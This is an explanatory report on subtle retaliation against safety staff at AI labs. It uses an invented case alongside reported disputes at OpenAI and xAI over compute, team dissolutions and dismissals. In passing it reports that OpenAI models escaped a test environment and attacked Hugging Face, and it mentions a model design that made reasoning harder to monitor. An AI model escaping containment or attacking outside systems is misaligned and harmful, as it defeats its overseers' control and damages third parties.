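# Subtle retaliation inside AI labs: sidelining, denial of resources and exclusion from decisions

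## What is subtle retaliation, and what can an AI lab withhold?

Subtle retaliation is harm an employer does to an employee for raising a concern, which stops short of dismissal and can pass for an ordinary management decision. AI labs can retaliate in some unusual ways because their staff depend on things that only the lab can give them, such as time on specialised chips, access to unreleased models and a say in whether those models are released.

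In an invented case, Ruth leads three people who test new models for dangerous abilities at a large AI company. At the end of March she writes to the executives in charge that the next model's launch date leaves no time to finish the tests. The company launches the model on the planned date. At the end of June Ruth has the same title and salary, but she has no compute (time on the chips that train and run AI models) for the coming quarter. Her three colleagues now work for a product team. She is no longer invited to the launch review, where the company decides whether and when to release a model. Nobody has told her that these changes are connected to her message.

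### Losing an argument, losing resources and being punished

Most definitions of retaliation share a core. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Retaliation in the Workplace* (2019) reduces it to two elements: someone raises an issue, and that person suffers as a result. The suffering may be overt or subtle, and managers or peers may cause it. Ruth has raised an issue and she has suffered losses, so everything turns on "as a result". The US government guide *know your rights*, archived in 2020, adds a measure of how bad the harm has to be. An adverse action is one that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern, and the guide warns that such actions can be hard to spot. (Courts apply their own thresholds, which differ from law to law.)

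Researchers who study whistleblowing call an employee who raises a concern about wrongdoing a reporter, whether the concern stays inside the organisation or goes outside it. Brown (2019), in *Clean as a whistle*, used the term in a survey of 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations. Only some reports are protected disclosures, meaning that their subject and recipient bring them under a whistleblower law. Under most such laws, Brown explains, a report that consists only of a personal grievance or a disagreement over policy gets no protection, while a report that mixes a grievance with a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing does. Ruth's wording therefore affects whether the law protects her. "We should wait two weeks" is a disagreement over policy, but "We have told customers that we finished tests which we never ran" may be a protected disclosure if she sends it to the right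 person.

Ruth lost an argument when the company launched on time, but that alone wronged nobody. Managers are entitled to consider an objection and decide against it, and at AI companies they often have to. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge executives at OpenAI and other leading companies and have repeatedly clashed with company strategy. In November 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, said that staff at both companies feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. The most sought-after scientists have the bargaining power to press such objections, which someone in Ruth's post usually lacks.

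People also lose resources for reasons unrelated to anything they said. In 2024, Google made a deal worth $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026), which recounts this, mentions no safety objection. A Chinese article of October 2026, 量子位's *硅谷AI现状*, reports that Demis Hassabis had long complained of too little compute for his projects, and that this played some part in his decision to step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. OpenAI also scaled back its own video generator, Sora, to free compute for its core services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative*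 (2026).

Punishment for speaking up may differ from these cases only in its cause, since the loss can be the same size and come through the same channels. The University of New Mexico tells its staff that an adverse action against someone who reported misconduct is retaliation when it has no business reason or departs from regular practice. The first half of that test works poorly at a company short of chips, which always has a business reason to cut somebody's compute. The shortage explains why some team had to lose compute, but not why it was Ruth's. Explaining that requires a comparator, a similar team whose leader raised no concern. A manager can also act from both motives, using a real shortage as an opportunity to punish someone for speaking up.

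Brown warns that people who report wrongdoing may easily mistake an organisation's failure to look after them for reprisal, and that informal harms can make deliberate reprisal easier to conceal. Brown therefore asks employers to watch for "repercussions", meaning all bad consequences of reporting, whether or not anyone intended them as punishment.

### The means of subtle retaliation

Reassignment is the most visible form of subtle retaliation. A line manager usually proposes the move, a director approves it and the personnel department files a transfer notice. The company can easily give an innocent reason, because AI companies reorganise their teams all the time. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes the changes to OpenAI's organisation chart as seemingly endless, with co-founder Greg Brockman now in charge of its consumer and business products and its infrastructure.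 Official lists of reprisals usually mention a move to a *less desirable* post, but at an AI lab the new post may be desirable. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and is moved to a coding product keeps her pay and may improve her prospects, but she loses her standing to speak about dangerous abilities because she no longer works on them. She has been sidelined, meaning that she keeps a job but loses influence. A company can also sideline someone by leaving her in her post and moving the important work elsewhere.

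More senior people decide who gets compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said that the vice president of research passed on refusals to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and that the chief technology officer helped make the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's request for comment. At Google, according to 量子位, the co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes moves resources himself to projects he considers important. A shortage of compute is always a possible innocent reason for a refusal, and raising money does not end the shortage quickly. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* notes that OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for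 infrastructure, in the same year that it cut Sora back. A researcher who is refused compute loses experiments, and the remaining record is an allocation table and a series of requests and refusals, which may not give reasons.

A lab can withhold headcount. When a manager requests a position, the heads of research and finance approve or reject it. Hiring freezes and more urgent needs elsewhere are common and often genuine reasons to reject one. A refusal leaves a record in the hiring system, but a team can also shrink without a refusal, because leaving a position empty after someone departs requires no decision. A safety team often loses engineering skill this way, since it needs engineers to build and maintain the software that runs its tests.

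Whoever owns the model, together with the security staff, usually controls access to models and documents. They can give a credible innocent reason for denying it, because companies restrict unreleased models to people who need them, to prevent theft, and an employee who has just moved teams may no longer officially need them. Brown's list of repercussions includes withholding information or resources that a person needs to do the job. Losing access to a model is a severe case, because a researcher who cannot query it cannot check what others claim about it. Computer systems normally log the date of each change in permissions, and often the name of whoever made it. These logs are good evidence, but the company holds them.

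An AI lab can take away an employee's seat in the launch review at no expense. The product lead or the executive who chairs the review decides whom to invite, and can say that smaller meetings go faster or that another colleague already speaks for safety. The excluded employee loses the chance to object while an objection can still change the outcome, and may not learn what the meeting decided. *Workplace Ostracism Seen through the Lens of Power* (2017) defines ostracism as failing to engage a colleague when it would be customary to do so, and notes that those responsible can easily pass it off as an oversight. *Leadership Ostracism Behaviors From the Target's Perspective* (2019) adds that exclusion can hinder a person's tasks without formally breaching the employment contract. It leaves little evidence, such as a calendar invitation that stopped or a name missing from the minutes.

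To publish a paper, a researcher typically needs approval from a research manager, and often from lawyers and communications staff. Any of them may have a sound reason to object, because the paper may reveal a trade secret, help someone misuse a model or not be good enough. Publications are the part of a researcher's record that other employers can see, and they are also how findings about risk reach people outside the lab. An outright refusal leaves comments in a review system. Keeping the paper in review until the conference deadline passes works as well and leaves less of a record, because nobody has refused it.

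Line managers give performance ratings, and in many large companies a group of managers then compares them across teams. A low rating may simply mean that the work fell short. But in a comment on internal social media quoted in *Breaking the silence* (2026), a study of mistreatment at work, one employee wrote that retaliation for a complaint always takes the form of a low rating. An employee interviewed for the same study said the threat is so effective because promotions, bonuses and training all depend on the rating. In *Weaponizing the Appraisal* (2026), a study of a Saudi multinational, an employee said that a formal complaint against a supervisor turns the person who complains into "the identified problem", somebody whom nobody can manage. These are employees' own accounts from workplaces very different from an AI lab, but the same kind of retaliation is possible wherever so many later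 decisions depend on one manager's judgement. A low rating leaves a fuller record than other forms of subtle retaliation, but the manager whose motives are in question writes that record.

A manager normally has to nominate an employee for promotion before a committee considers the case. Places are few, and a manager may pass someone over because other candidates are stronger. An employee who is never nominated lacks the file, and perhaps the written reasons, that she would have had if the committee had rejected her. She also loses the higher pay and the authority that would have made her next objection harder to ignore.

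Finally, equity grants are shares or rights to shares that a company gives employees on top of salary. Senior managers often approve them in yearly rounds that follow the ratings. New grants are usually discretionary, so a small one needs little explanation. The recipient may not notice that hers was small, because the grant letter states only her own amount and colleagues seldom know each other's grants. Fear of losing equity they have already earned can also keep employees quiet. Some of Kahn's sources at OpenAI asked for anonymity for this reason; the company's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of leavers who criticised it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that he had not known of the clause, that the company had never enforced it and that it was changing the paperwork.

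### From lost compute to a poor rating

An ordinary budget cut makes work harder, but a sales manager without travel money can still telephone customers. An empirical safety researcher, who learns about models by training and testing them, has no such substitute for compute. She cannot rent chips elsewhere, because the model she studies is not allowed to leave the company's computers. Half the compute also gives her less than half the result, because she learns little from an experiment meant to compare five versions of a model if she can run only three. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's Superalignment team did publish research, but that the lack of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas.

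The missing results can then serve as a reason for the next decision. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth and her manager agree in January on eight studies for the year, two per quarter. Each study takes 25 training runs (five versions of a model, each trained five times), and each run takes 2,000 chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. One study therefore takes 50,000 chip-hours, a quarter's work takes 100,000 and the year's plan takes 400,000.

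| Quarter | Chip-hours granted | Studies planned | Studies finished | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 100,000 | 2 | 2 | Goals met; objection to the launch at the end of March |
| April–June | 30,000 | 2 | 0 | One study incomplete; request for 20,000 more chip-hours refused |
| July–September | 0 | 2 | 0 | No results |
| October–December | 0 | 2 | 0 | Two of eight goals met; rating "below expectations" |

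In the second quarter, Ruth has enough compute for 15 of 25 runs, enough to cover three versions of the model. The 20,000 chip-hours she asks for would have let her finish one study. Without them, she can't report anything from the 30,000 she used. She has no compute at all from July, and in December her manager writes, accurately, that she delivered a quarter of what she had agreed to.

A colleague who raised no concern kept the full 400,000 chip-hours and finished seven of eight studies. The colleague used about 57,000 chip-hours per finished study and Ruth used 65,000, so they used their compute almost equally well. Yet the colleague met 88 per cent of the goals and Ruth met 25 per cent, almost entirely because of the difference in allocation. At the next budget meeting, the colleague's team will look like the better investment. The promotion committee and whoever sets the equity grants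 will also see the rating.

Everyone who makes the later decisions can act in good faith. The manager who writes the rating may never have heard of the message in March, and the committee may apply its rules to everyone alike. If an executive cut the compute in April because of that message, one retaliatory decision has led to several honest, documented ones. The lab can then use the poor rating retroactively to explain why Ruth lost her team. Lawyers call a stated reason that hides the real one a pretext, and this kind of rating is an unusually convincing pretext because every figure in it is true.

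Ruth would have ended the year with the same two studies and the same rating if the company had taken her compute for an innocent reason, such as a product with too many users. That would be unfair to her, but it wouldn't be retaliation. Her manager could also reasonably reply that good researchers adapt by using smaller models, turning to theory, or writing up the risks they can assess without new experiments. The company may fairly judge her by new goals if somebody told her in April that they had changed, but not if her written goals still called for eight studies in December, because it had made that work impossible.

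### Work-related and social retaliation

In *Raising voice, risking retaliation* (2003), the psychologists Lilia Cortina and Vicki Magley divided retaliation into two kinds. Work retaliation changes a person's job for the worse, through dismissal, demotion, a poor appraisal or a cut in hours, for example. These acts tend to be tangible, formal and documented in employment records. Social retaliation damages a person's relations with others at work through insults, blame, threats or the silent treatment, and it often leaves no document. Cortina and Magley counted acts of both kinds if the instigator meant them as reprisals or the target perceived them that way. Their definition is therefore wider than one that requires a causal link, and a survey that uses it will include some people whom nobody meant to punish.

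Work retaliation clearly includes punishing someone through reassignment, ratings, promotion or equity grants, and the personnel department keeps records of most of these decisions. It also includes denying her compute, headcount or access to models and documents, because that changes what she can do in her job. Refusing to let her publish counts too, though it also harms her standing among researchers elsewhere. These four denials don't fit the category neatly, because they change the job as much as a demotion would but, like the silent treatment, leave no record in the personnel file.

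Exclusion from the launch review belongs under both headings. If Ruth's role includes advising on releases, losing her seat takes away part of her job. It also shows her colleagues that she is out of favour, and they may start leaving her out of lesser meetings and conversations without being told to. This is social retaliation only if they do it because she spoke up. Some may have no reason to work with her now that she has no team or chips.

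An investigator would need to look beyond Ruth's personnel file, which for April to June would show an unchanged title, an unchanged salary and no appraisal. The changes would appear in the allocation table, the organisation chart and the launch review calendar.

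## Did OpenAI punish its safety teams or give priority to other work?

The best-known dispute over compute for safety research concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which existed from July 2023 to May 2024. There is no public table of the compute the team requested and received, so the evidence consists of OpenAI's pledge of compute, statements by people who resigned, and what anonymous staff told journalists. The former and anonymous staff agree that the team was short of chips but disagree about when the shortage began. The former employees who have spoken under their own names mostly blame the company's priorities rather than retaliation.

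### The pledge of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. This required a great many chips, so OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date", over four years.

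The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it did not cover anything the company acquired later. OpenAI did not specify how much the team would get in any one year, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team. The promise could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

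An invented example shows how far apart these readings are. One unit is a year's use of 1 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company therefore starts with 100 units a year, 20 per cent of which is 20 units. It then buys enough chips to bring its total to 300 units a year.

| What the pledge might mean | Units a year for alignment | Share of a fleet of 300 |
|---|---|---|
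| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 60 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 compute, in each of four years | 20 | 6.7% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 1.7% |
| 20 units in total, most of them in the fourth year | 2, 2, 2, then 14 | 0.7%, then 4.7% |

The pledge's wording rules out only the top row. With an even spread, OpenAI could satisfy that wording while giving the work a sixtieth of its chips.

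The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. Whether that broke OpenAI's promise depends on how fast its compute had grown. Spread evenly over four years, the promised 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023 comes to 5 per cent a year. The reported share would match that if OpenAI's compute had grown to between two and a half and five times its July 2023 level during the team's ten months. If it had grown less, the team got less than an even share, though OpenAI could still say that most of the compute was due later. On the most generous reading, it had until July 2027 to deliver, three years after it dissolved the team. Kahn's sources all said that the team never got anything close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023, but that would also be true if it had received 5 per cent.

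There is also a dispute about who was supposed to get the compute. In July 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20 per cent pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the pledge and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team. In a post of 1 August 2024 that NDTV quoted, Altman likewise promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company.

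OpenAI's July 2023 announcement partly supports Altman. It called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI pledged the compute to aligning superintelligent systems, and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI counts tests of current products towards the 20 per cent, it has widened the pledge to cover work it would have done anyway. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", which makes the pledge sound bigger than it was.

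The pledge is too vague to show what the team could expect before anyone in it fell out with the leadership. It also did not create a protected budget, since the team still had to get its chips through the same quarterly process as everyone else.

### From the first refusals to the team's end

Kahn's sources said the team's regular budget included far less compute than it had been promised, and higher-ups routinely rejected its requests for "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face with a superintelligent system.

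By then the team had lost one of its leaders, Sutskever. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. He then said publicly that he regretted his part and signed an employee letter calling on the board to resign. The staff revolt brought Altman back within days, and Sutskever left the board. He never returned to work, although he did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. Kahn's sources said that after the crisis he had no access to the team's research and played no role in directing it, contradicting reports that he was still leading the team remotely.

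Five of those sources said that the team's compute problems grew worse after the crisis. A sixth disagreed, saying that the team had had these problems from the start. Both accounts may be right, since the problems could have existed from the start and then worsened after the crisis.

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike announced his the next day. That Friday, Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort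 preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society.

Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". This was a serious charge, because the company had said that superintelligence could cause human extinction. But he did not say that anyone had cut his compute because he, Sutskever or their colleagues had raised objections.

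Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer post, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development, and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe. Leike's team existed to study those future models. Its chips may therefore have gone elsewhere partly because the leadership disagreed with the team about which safety research was useful.

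OpenAI then broke up the team. Kahn reported that after Leike resigned, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. But OpenAI told CNN (2024) that it had begun to dissolve the team "in recent weeks". If the company acted only after both leaders had left, it may have been dealing with a team that had nobody to run it. If it began earlier, it was taking the team apart while Leike still led it, which may have been one of his reasons for leaving.

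OpenAI said it could pursue the same goals better with the researchers spread across its other groups. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the argument for ending their isolation seriously, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The researchers kept their jobs, but it is much less clear whether they kept any influence over how OpenAI prepared for superintelligence.

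### Was it punishment?

The shortage could plausibly have been punishment. Sutskever, who co-led the team, had tried to remove Altman as chief executive. Altman returned with more power than before, and most of Kahn's sources dated the worst of the shortage from that moment. Sutskever had prepared a memo for independent board members at their request, and lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later asked him why he had not sent it to Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he answered that if Altman had known of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". This is evidence of what Sutskever expected, but it doesn't show what Altman did to the team afterwards.

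Cutting the team's compute would have been an odd way to retaliate for Sutskever's memo or vote, because it would have hurt about 25 researchers who had neither written the memo nor cast the vote. Employers do sometimes punish a group for its leader's objection, but several facts make it hard to establish that OpenAI did so here.

One is the timing, because executives were already refusing compute before the vote if the sixth source is right. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported from the trial that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted. His private doubts were therefore older than the team itself, but executives couldn't have punished him for objections they didn't know about, and he had taken care to hide the memo from Altman. Leike's disagreements are harder to date. He seems to have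 voiced them to the leadership, but "quite some time" could mean four months or a year. If he was already arguing with executives in the summer of 2023, even the earliest refusals may have come after dissent.

Murati's reported role in the decisions also makes retaliation seem less likely. Sutskever testified that he got most or all of the screenshots in his memo from her, and she later testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. It would be strange if she had withheld chips from Sutskever's team to avenge Altman. But others were involved, and she may have been applying a budget that somebody else had set.

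The team may also have lost compute because Sutskever was no longer there to argue for it. Kahn's sources said that he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to do so successfully. Once he stopped coming to work, the team would have done worse in budget meetings even if nobody bore it a grudge, which would explain why the shortage grew worse in November. The worsening shortage would still be a consequence of his dissent, but only through his absence.

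Other people who left gave accounts similar to Leike's. Saunders (2024), a former employee, told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He blamed industry-wide incentives to put rapid development first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person) were still at OpenAI. He described the others as "individually giving up" while the company turned towards products. Both critics had little reason to spare OpenAI, yet they described people losing out in a competition for resources and did not mention reprisals. That omission is weaker evidence against reprisals than it seems, because someone whose request an executive turns down rarely learns the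 real reason.

### Did other researchers go short as well?

The strongest support for the view that OpenAI was giving priority to other work, rather than punishing its safety teams, would be proof that it treated its other long-term research the same way in 2023 and 2024. The available evidence is from later. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based on interviews with ten current and former employees, describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that executives often refused those who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to validate their research. (Ruth's 15 runs out of 25 would be an example of the latter.) The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected.

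People close to Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, said that the leadership rejected even his requests for compute and staff. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. They said the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the company's existing methods were more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years. Nothing in the report suggests that he had raised a safety concern.

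Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the claim that the company had turned away from long-term research. He said such research still received the majority of its compute and included hundreds of projects that extended beyond any single product. This is compatible with what the researchers said, since the company can spend most of its compute on research and still refuse many researchers' requests for it. Large labs often complain that they lack the data-centre capacity for speculative research, according to a Fortune (2026) article on why staff were leaving a smaller rival.

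These cases show that OpenAI refuses compute to people it has no obvious reason to punish, and that a dispute about science can end the same way as Leike's dispute about safety. But they are a poor comparison for Superalignment because they happened two years later, after Murati had left and when competition from Google and Anthropic was fiercer. OpenAI had also publicly promised Superalignment a fifth of its compute, and had made no such promise to Tworek or the Sora team. It needed a better reason than scarce chips to refuse Superalignment, because it knew chips were scarce when it made the promise.

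Rather than punishing its safety teams, OpenAI may have put its products and preferred research first when chips were short, and a team with distant goals and an absent leader lost out. This explains the known facts at least as well as punishment does, and it doesn't require a hidden motive. That is a reason to prefer this explanation for now, but it doesn't rule out punishment.

OpenAI's records could probably settle the question, especially a list of every team's budget and flex requests from July 2023 to May 2024, with each decision and its date. If executives refused Superalignment's requests because resources were scarce and other work had priority, the list should show that they also refused its requests before November 2023 and refused other long-term projects about as often. If they were punishing the team, the refusal rate should have risen after November for Superalignment but not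 for comparable teams.

The loss of Sutskever's influence would produce that second pattern too, so the list alone would not prove punishment. An investigator would also need the messages in which executives discussed the refusals. It would help to know what happened to the projects after the researchers moved to other groups. If executives rejected an experiment in March 2024 but approved it in June with no increase in available chips, they probably objected to the team or its leaders rather than to the experiment.

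### Later changes to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work since then. Most of these changes look like sidelining from outside, but none of the people most directly involved is known to have publicly alleged reprisal.

In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of Preparedness, the team he had set up the year before to assess whether models posed catastrophic risks, and gave him a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI called this a "bigger role within the research organization", but Palazzolo wrote in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that it did not look nearly as prominent as his old one. Altman said that Madry was working on a very important research project and that two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over Preparedness. NDTV reported that Madry did not immediately respond to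 requests for comment.

There is no public account of Madry raising a concern before OpenAI reassigned him. The company reassigned him less than a week before the senators sent their letter about safety, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, so the letter cannot have provoked the decision.

In October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was resigning from OpenAI and that the AGI Readiness team, which he led, was disbanding. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for increasingly powerful AI. Brundage presented his exit as his own choice, and NBC DFW reported that he expected his research to have more impact outside the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. According to Quartz, the team's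 economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist and the others went to various teams.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on the same team, gave a less favorable account under oath in May 2026. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that OpenAI let members of the dissolved teams look for other jobs in the company, but she saw no openings for the work she wanted to do, so she left. An offer of another job can therefore be of little use to a specialist. As a witness for OpenAI's opponent, Campbell could have described a reprisal, but the report of her testimony mentions none. The jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), but it was not deciding whether OpenAI had retaliated against its safety staff.

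In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment and transferred its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer first reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, whereas Superalignment ran experiments on how to control a superintelligent system, so it is misleading to call Mission Alignment its successor, as some later articles do. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the company was spreading safety and mission work across research and product teams at the time. Gizmodo noted that Achiam resigned that July, days before news that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving too. Neither Achiam nor the seven transferred employees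 are known to have alleged retaliation.

Heidecke's exit came with a larger reorganisation, in which Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. In a memo quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen argued that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product than an independent one. Both could be true, since the team might take part in more decisions but have less influence over them. Chen thanked Heidecke in the memo, and no claim by Heidecke of retaliation has become public.

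In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed Preparedness as well, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI denied closing the team, and a spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which includes the denial, says nobody disputes that the work was divided, only whether the team still exists. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to study AI systems that improve themselves. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the article contains no allegation of reprisal. Leike, by now an outside critic, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour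 of shiny products, much the same complaint he had made two years earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who called some of that summer's departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The heads of safety and ethics left in the same wave as the chief revenue officer and other commercial executives, and the source did not say who had underperformed.

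The Next Web also set out a case for dividing up Preparedness, which is that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers see problems sooner. In early August, after the reported split, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. Evidently someone at OpenAI could still delay a model, but the company has not said who.

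## What do other AI company staff say happened to them?

Nobody involved in OpenAI's later reorganisations has publicly called them a reprisal, but former employees of OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta have said they lost their jobs in reprisal. Several of them also describe subtler harms that came first, such as a formal warning, a blocked paper or a run of worsening reviews. The companies have mostly answered that the person broke a rule or did poor work. No court is known to have found retaliation in any of these cases.

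### Devin Kim and the presentation at xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2024. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim was one of xAI's first hires of 2024 and rose to a key leadership position within months.

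Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, in ways ranging from encouraging discrimination to helping weapons of mass destruction spread. He says Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Ba abruptly dismissed Kim in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present to xAI's leadership on safety.

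The lawsuit alleges that Musk, the head of the company, already wanted the safeguards Kim was asking for. That would give Ba a motive for dismissing Kim, because a presentation to the leadership might have revealed that Ba was ignoring instructions. This reasoning depends on Kim's account of what Musk wanted and what the slides would have said. If Ba had only rejected the safeguards, Kim would have lost an argument, as Ruth did when her company launched on time. The dismissal also excluded Kim from a meeting where he was supposed to speak. It would help to know whether a colleague gave the presentation instead, and whether it still included his criticisms.

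The timing is some evidence of retaliation, but not strong evidence, because someone who complains repeatedly will have complained recently whenever the company dismisses him. The planned presentation is a more specific event, so it would help to know whether Ba first discussed dismissing Kim with the personnel department before it was scheduled. If so, the presentation can't have been the trigger, although the earlier complaints still could have been. Kim's early promotion shows that xAI once thought well of him, but not how it rated his work a year later. The press reports of the suit mention no earlier cut to his staff, compute or pay.

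xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and there is no publicly known answer or ruling since. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) places the suit a few months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. That uproar makes Kim's warnings look well founded, but it came after Ba had dismissed him and can't show why Ba did so.

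Both sides had other interests in June. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation, when bad publicity could do the most damage, and a week after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, named him its president. Companies about to sell shares tend to say little in public anyway. None of this makes his account less likely to be true. His complaint gives only his side, but it makes specific claims about dates, people and instructions, which xAI's emails should confirm or contradict if the case gets far enough for them to be disclosed.

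### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also took part in the audit.

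All three had argued for particular safety policies inside the company. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Balesni was working across the company on its commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, according to a letter the three wrote after their dismissal. In July more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown. The three allege that they were punished for how they worked, especially for talking to outside researchers. The press reports do not identify a single complaint, like Ruth's message in March, after which OpenAI turned against any of them.

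#### The leak investigation

On 1 September, the technology publication The Information ran an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says the model reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and that month its security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

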